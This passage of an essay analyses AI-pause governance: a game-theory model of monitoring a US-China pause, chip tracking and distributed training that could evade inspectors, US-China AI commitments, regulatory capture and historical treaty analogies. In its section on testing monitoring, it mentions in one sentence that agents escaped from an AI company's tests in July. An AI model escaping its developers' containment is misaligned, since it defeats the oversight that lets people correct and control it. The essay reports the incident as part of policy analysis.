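2. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, where *p* is the chance that inspectors catch it in time. This is less than 2.5 once *p* is above about 0.32.
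3. "In time" means before the follower catches up. The faster it could do so, the more monitoring the two countries need each month.
4. A shared pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the assumed price, that buys a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat within 6.9 months.

An agreement to hold back can last if the country that is behind would need at least 6.9 months to catch up by cheating. But each country must also expect the other to keep to the agreement, as in the stag hunt of game theory.

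Growing computing power shortens the time a secret project needs. The models stay as they are during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts in month 18 has to make the same progress as one that starts on the first day, but it has eight times the computing power.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
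|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so the countries stop gaining from the agreement after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a cheating country to catch up before it ends, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the catch-up time from shortening, since nothing else in the model shortens it during a pause.

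Gan chose the values of pausing, racing and cheating, and the price of monitoring, for illustration. None of these inputs were measured, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The more useful result is that two countries can keep the same gap between their models and still have less time to respond each month.

An agreement of this kind works best when both sides think a race would be very bad but not almost certainly fatal. The example assumes that a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. With the scenario's own figure of 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and could not deter anyone. After 6.1 months, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but by month 10.4 the monitoring would cost too much.

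Evenly matched rivals would find it even harder to hold back together. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not agree to hold back unless monitoring became cheaper.

### How governments could lose the option

Gan assumes that inspectors can find a secret project with enough funding. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize) describes how that could stop being true. The regime in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) would ban training runs above a limit on computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the limit useless. People could keep using existing models.

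Such a regime depends on knowing where the chips are. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in a few large data centres, and very few factories make the best chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely, and governments might hide some in military sites before a ban. A government could choose to reveal the chips it had hidden, but once many thousands of small buyers have chips, finding them all may be impossible.

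Distributed training, in which many small groups of chips work together over a network, could let someone train a dangerous model without any site large enough for inspectors to monitor. Better methods make this easier by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce it by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 100 chips would be enough in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in less than two at the fast rate.

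Automated research may be the hardest of these developments to reverse. Fairly few people can advance frontier AI today, so a government might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. That safeguard would help little if AI systems could do the research themselves. Such a system might take tens of thousands of chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

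Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep their production concentrated and develop monitoring methods now, because nobody will know exactly when it has become too late to act. This argument from option value is strong if the preparations have few drawbacks, as Barnett thinks. Some damage diplomatic relations, though. Export controls can keep chip production concentrated, but when the United States uses them against China, it antagonises the country whose agreement it would need most.

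Political obstacles to inspection are easier to overcome than technical ones. In 1963, Khrushchev would allow no more than a few visits a year, but the United States and the Soviet Union later let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites under the START treaties. They still distrusted each other, but they had come to value the treaties' limits enough to accept the intrusion.

### Reassuring the side that is behind

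A country that is losing the race could also attack the leader before it is too late. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could make such an attack less likely. They use "restraint" to mean a promise not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI, so a state could show restraint without slowing its AI development.

A state's promise not to dominate its rivals is weak evidence on its own, because a state that planned to dominate them would make the same promise. An expensive gesture adds little, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack and would willingly pay for it. The rival also has to believe that the promise will survive a change of leaders and a huge increase in American power.

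Patell and Guest therefore prefer penalties that the United States would suffer only if it broke its word. It could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a country on the verge of permanent dominance might accept that loss, or take the chips back by force.

The United States could also build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Inspectors of a pause would have to do much the same. More modest measures include giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave.

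These measures would not reassure a rival that was certain the United States planned to destroy it. Patell and Guest argue that real governments will be much less sure of American intentions and of whether AI can give anyone the power to do that. A government that unsure may need only a little reassurance to decide against a war that could turn nuclear. That seems right, but the measures would do little to stop it from racing, since it could still want the technology for itself.

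A pause also has to look fair to the country that is behind. Hatz describes research on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, once each could destroy the other. China might see an AI pause that froze an American lead as another Baruch Plan. Similarly, in Gan's model, an agreement lasts 18.9 months if the leader would get half of the control over what follows, but only 2.9 months if the leader would get 60 percent, because the follower gains less from keeping it.

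### What the United States and China have agreed

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports. Xi Jinping visited the White House a few days later, and afterwards the American government put two commitments in writing.

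The United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet again by November. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes these terms from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the fact sheet doesn't specify which incidents the countries must report. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

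Everything else rests on officials' statements. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which adds that the United States had tightened its chip export rules just before the meeting. The two leaders' public positions remained far apart, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) showed the same day.

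On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise in November 2024, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of their meeting.

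None of these commitments requires either country to slow AI development, and none provides for inspections. The incident channel could still be useful. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban. But by then they had spent five years negotiating about tests, whereas the American and Chinese governments have not announced any negotiations on a pause.

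### What would settle it

Governments could test monitoring before they agree to a treaty. One team could hide forbidden training runs among the ordinary work of several data centres, and inspectors could try to find them with the tools the treaty would allow. In Gan's example, the inspectors would need to find about a third of the runs within seven months, at a price both countries would pay. If they found only one in ten, a treaty would be little better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

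A one-in-three chance of catching a cheat may not be enough, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed two times out of three. If each government insisted that a cheat have no more than a 5 percent chance of success, monitoring would cost each of them about 6.7 at the start of the pause, far more than the 1.5 they gain by pausing. That cost would have to fall by a factor of about four and a half before they would agree to such a pause.

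Researchers could also test how well a model close to the frontier can be trained on small groups of chips in different places. If this worked nearly as well as training in one large data centre, inspecting such centres would not be enough, and shared restraint would require much more intrusive searches. If the results were still poor after several years of effort, governments would have more time than Barnett fears.

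The political question is simpler to test. The two governments could exchange lists of their largest data centres and let each other visit a few. They could also show whether they will report embarrassing incidents, since a government that will not admit to an accident is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors look for a secret project. If agents escape from an American company's tests again, as OpenAI's did in July, the United States could warn China within days, and China could do the same after an escape there.

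## Who decides, and who gains

Even if inspectors could catch every secret project, someone would still have to set the limits and decide who must obey them. A company that shelves its own model chooses to give something up, but a country that can't buy chips because another government blocks the sale isn't showing restraint, because it has no choice.

Talk of maturity can hide this difference. If people think of humanity as an adolescent, some will be tempted to cast themselves as the adults. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", because their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". Britain and France took most of the territories, and the people who lived there had no vote on whether they were ready to govern themselves.

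### Rules that suit the leader

Five days after Amodei's September essay, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf argued that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace of AI. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that it was not strong enough to make him delay selling Anthropic's shares. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise any that get in its way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require every developer to run the kind of tests and audits Anthropic already runs.

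Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company can restrain it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. Without that threat, he expects something more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Pay is part of the problem, because an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the equally skilled Anthropic employee at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

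The economist Bruce Yandle described a more general pattern in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers gained from the same bans because they had Sunday's customers to themselves. In 2023 Andreessen applied the comparison to AI. In his version, the bootleggers were the company heads who wanted regulation that would protect them from start-ups and free models.

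A rule can be good even if the people who support it profit from it. DuPont expected to sell substitutes when it supported limits on CFCs, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. A rule that no powerful company wanted might also never pass. Still, Yandle's pattern suggests that a good rule may go wrong in its details, because companies keep lobbying over them after the public has stopped paying attention.

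It therefore helps to ask which companies each detail would burden. A limit on model capabilities stops the most advanced company first, so that company gives something up by supporting it. Fixed costs are harder on small companies. A $50 million audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A simultaneous freeze on all companies also benefits the leader, which can keep selling the best model while nobody catches up.

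Judged this way, Amodei's proposals are mixed. His capability thresholds would apply to Anthropic as soon as to any other company, but controls on chip sales to China burden it little and hold back some of its competitors. By November he also wanted the government or licensed bodies to have the power to block releases, which answers much of Karpf's complaint about enforcement but not his complaint that the industry is shaping its own rules. Karpf mentions an alternative from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

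### Trusted and untrusted states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave a legal advantage to the countries that were already ahead. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one. In return, members may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have their weapons. India refused to sign, and after it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the politician Jaswant Singh defended the tests in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

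Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can argue that states without weapons gained too, since each had less reason to fear that its neighbors would build the bomb. About 190 states have joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Still, many members resent that the treaty allows some states nuclear weapons and denies them to the rest. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

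Some Chinese critics think Americans want a similar division for AI. In the essay urging companies to slow down, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that the whole world would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

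The state-run newspaper Global Times developed the criticism over the following days. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, while Amodei wanted to slow down and keep that edge. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, concluded that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) also claimed, much as Karpf had, that the companies wanted to protect their market dominance, since they were still adding computing power and launching new models while calling for a slowdown.

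Amodei distinguishes between states by how they are governed, rather than by which acquired the technology first, as the 1968 treaty does, because he fears what an authoritarian state would do with very powerful AI. Many people in democracies will find this distinction reasonable. But he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, and Chinese officials are unlikely to sign an agreement that starts from the premise that their government can't be trusted with the technology.

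The Chinese criticism has weaknesses too. China is one of the five states that the 1968 treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. Some Chinese advisers also seem to object to slowing down in general, not just to unequal terms. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back. Other Chinese statements leave more room for an agreement. An expert quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) said that no winner could escape the risks of AI, which is a reason to limit everyone.

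The United States could test how much the unfairness matters by offering China equal terms. Both countries would accept the same limit on training and the same inspections, and the United States would relax its chip controls in stages as the inspections succeeded. If China still refused, unfairness was probably not the main obstacle. If the United States refused to make the offer, the Chinese critics would have a stronger case.

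### The power to enforce

Carlsmith supports preparing to slow AI down, but his biggest worry about a slowdown is that it could concentrate power. The worry hardly applies to a company that drops out of the race, and he thinks it applies only weakly to regulation within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete under its rules. An AI regulator could work the same way. A company would submit evidence that its next system was safe, and neutral officials would examine it, keep the company's secrets and decide whether the company could proceed.

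Rival countries would find it much harder to keep the people who judge whether AI is safe separate from the people who build it. If a pause is meant to end, someone has to decide when the next model is safe, and may need to study its design in detail. An international body would probably employ people from both countries, so each would expect its secrets to reach the other and speed up any hidden project there. The leading country would have the most to lose. The rivals might therefore merge their work into a single project, or one country might become strong enough to impose limits on the rest. In either case, the people who decided whether AI could advance would also control the most advanced AI.

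A ban with no provision for resuming would avoid this problem, since nobody would have to approve a new model. But it would give up the chance to go ahead later, and someone would still have to enforce it. Carlsmith thinks that inspectors could limit computing power fairly well for a few years. They would need surveillance he finds much scarier than what tracking chips requires to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms.

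The best reply is that AI may concentrate power even more if nobody restrains it. One company or government could pull far ahead, and a slower pace would give people time to strengthen the checks on whoever leads. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible and does not try to settle which effect is larger. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent and giving their powers an expiry date.

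Expiry dates may be the weakest of these safeguards. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It seems more important to stop the bodies that approve AI systems from building or using them, because officials without access to a powerful system have less to gain from abusing their position.

### Jonas and rule by the wise

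Hans Jonas called restraint the "second best" to wisdom. He wanted people to give the forecast of doom more weight but worried that democracies could not do so. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1980), he argued that representative governments answer only to present interests. "The non-existent has no lobby", he wrote, and by the time people not yet born can complain, those responsible will be dead.

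In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Hans Jonas considered what kind of government could impose the necessary sacrifices if an ecological catastrophe were close. He thought that a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might have advantages, and admired the ability of Marxist movements to inspire people to go without. He also considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good, as Plato's rulers do with their "noble lie". Critics have accused him of wanting an enlightened elite to rule.

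Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, offers the most generous reading of Jonas. He argues that Jonas described tyranny, as he described ecological disaster, to frighten people into changing while they could still choose. Jonas wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", but he also hoped that the grim truth might inspire people without a lie.

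This reading fits those passages, but it probably excuses too much. Late in life, Jonas told *Der Spiegel* that democracy in its present form was unsuited to the problem, which sounds more like a conclusion than a warning. Dinneen himself asks whether a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny has ever existed. Even if one did, people would have no safe way to remove it once its intentions or information worsened.

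However, Jonas's ethics don't require his politics. Coyne (2017), in the thesis *Phenomenology and Teleology*, finds that Jonas never gave his ethics a satisfactory political form, but that his later work moved towards a republican idea of citizenship. Pommier (2019), in *The Problem of Environmental Democracy*, uses Jonas's principle to support a politics based on public deliberation.

Some democracies have appointed officials to represent future people. Since 2016, Wales has had a future generations commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001, whose holder could ask for time to examine bills, but let it lapse after five years. Future people could not vote to keep the post, a difficulty Jonas would have recognised.

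### What a fair procedure might contain

A procedure can be fairer than any of the people who take part in it. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, propose four things that researchers and the institutions around them should do:

- **Anticipation** means asking early what a technology might lead to, including uses its inventors don't intend.
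- **Reflection**, which they call reflexivity, means examining one's own assumptions and commitments, such as a belief that more research is always good.
- **Inclusion** means hearing from people outside the usual circle of experts and funders.
- **Responsiveness** means being able and willing to change course because of what the other three reveal.

The other requirements have little effect without the fourth. A company that consults the public after fixing its release date may be inclusive, but the people it consults can't affect what happens. The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 also falls short of the framework, because patients who might benefit from faster progress, people in other countries, and critics who want AI to stop had no part in it.

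The framework grew partly out of a British project, SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). In 2010 three public research councils funded it to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The researchers planned a field trial with a balloon tethered one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. They would pump a small, practically harmless amount of water up a hose and spray it into the air to learn how a much taller system might behave.

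The councils made the trial depend on an independent review. In June 2011 a panel assessed whether the team had addressed safety, complied with regulations, explained the project clearly, considered its future uses and found out what the public and other interested groups thought. The panel was satisfied with the first two but asked for more work on the other three. In September the councils postponed the trial. Campaigners led by the ETC Group, which monitors new technologies, wanted it cancelled because they feared that even a harmless test would be a step towards using the technology.

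In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, announced that the team had called off the trial. He cited the lack of international rules for such experiments and his concern about a patent application for a similar delivery system. A team member and an adviser to the workshop that produced the project had filed the application before the project began, and other team members learned of it only later. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

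The panel delayed the trial but never rejected it, and the researchers themselves made the final decision to withdraw it. REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study from a British assessment of university research, therefore claims too much when it states that applying the framework resulted in the withdrawal. Universities receive money for research with a large impact, so they have reason to claim credit. The review probably did help, because the delay gave the team time to consider questions that a safety check would have missed.

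The case is also weak evidence that the procedure could restrain AI companies. The SPICE researchers depended on the councils for money, and the trial was a small part of their work. A company with billions of dollars at stake would have much more reason to resist. Such a procedure also binds only those who submit to it. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. Mexico announced the following January that it would ban such experiments.

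The trial's cancellation does not prove that it was the right decision either. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues discussed the trial with 32 members of the public. Nearly all were willing to let it go ahead, although very few were comfortable with using the technology on the climate. The campaigners wanted the trial stopped. Inclusion revealed both views, but someone still had to decide how much weight to give each.

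### Restraint by law

Many people will never agree to a limit, however fair the procedure, so a government may have to compel them. In a criticism of Jonas that Dinneen reports, Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls the noble lie, a deception meant to serve the public good, self-contradictory because it imposes a responsibility that should come from freedom. If she is right, a society that holds a technology back only because its rulers force or trick it isn't mature.

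Her objection is convincing for individuals. A company that obeys a ban only to avoid a fine hasn't shown good character. But societies act partly through their laws, and a law can express what most of their members want even though it compels the rest. The important questions seem to be whether the people who live under the law had a real say in it, and whether they still support it once they know what they have to give up.

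In the 1970s, Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. In November 1978, Austrians voted against opening it by 50.5 percent to 49.5. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant never ran. The result imposed restraint on nearly half the voters, and some of the others may have voted no mainly because the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he would resign if he lost. The vote alone is therefore weak evidence of maturity. Stronger evidence is that Austria kept the ban for decades when it could have repealed it, and added it to the constitution in 1999.

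People can choose restraint freely and keep to it for decades, but their support doesn't prove that the decision was wise. The utilities built a coal-fired station nearby, and its smoke may well have harmed more people than a properly run reactor would have.

Austrians could at least vote on a nuclear plant in their own country. If the United States and China agreed to pause AI, people in India or Nigeria might wait longer for new medicines without having had any say, although the pause might also protect them from a catastrophe they had no part in causing. The agreement would be easier to defend if their governments could join it, see the evidence and help decide when to end it.
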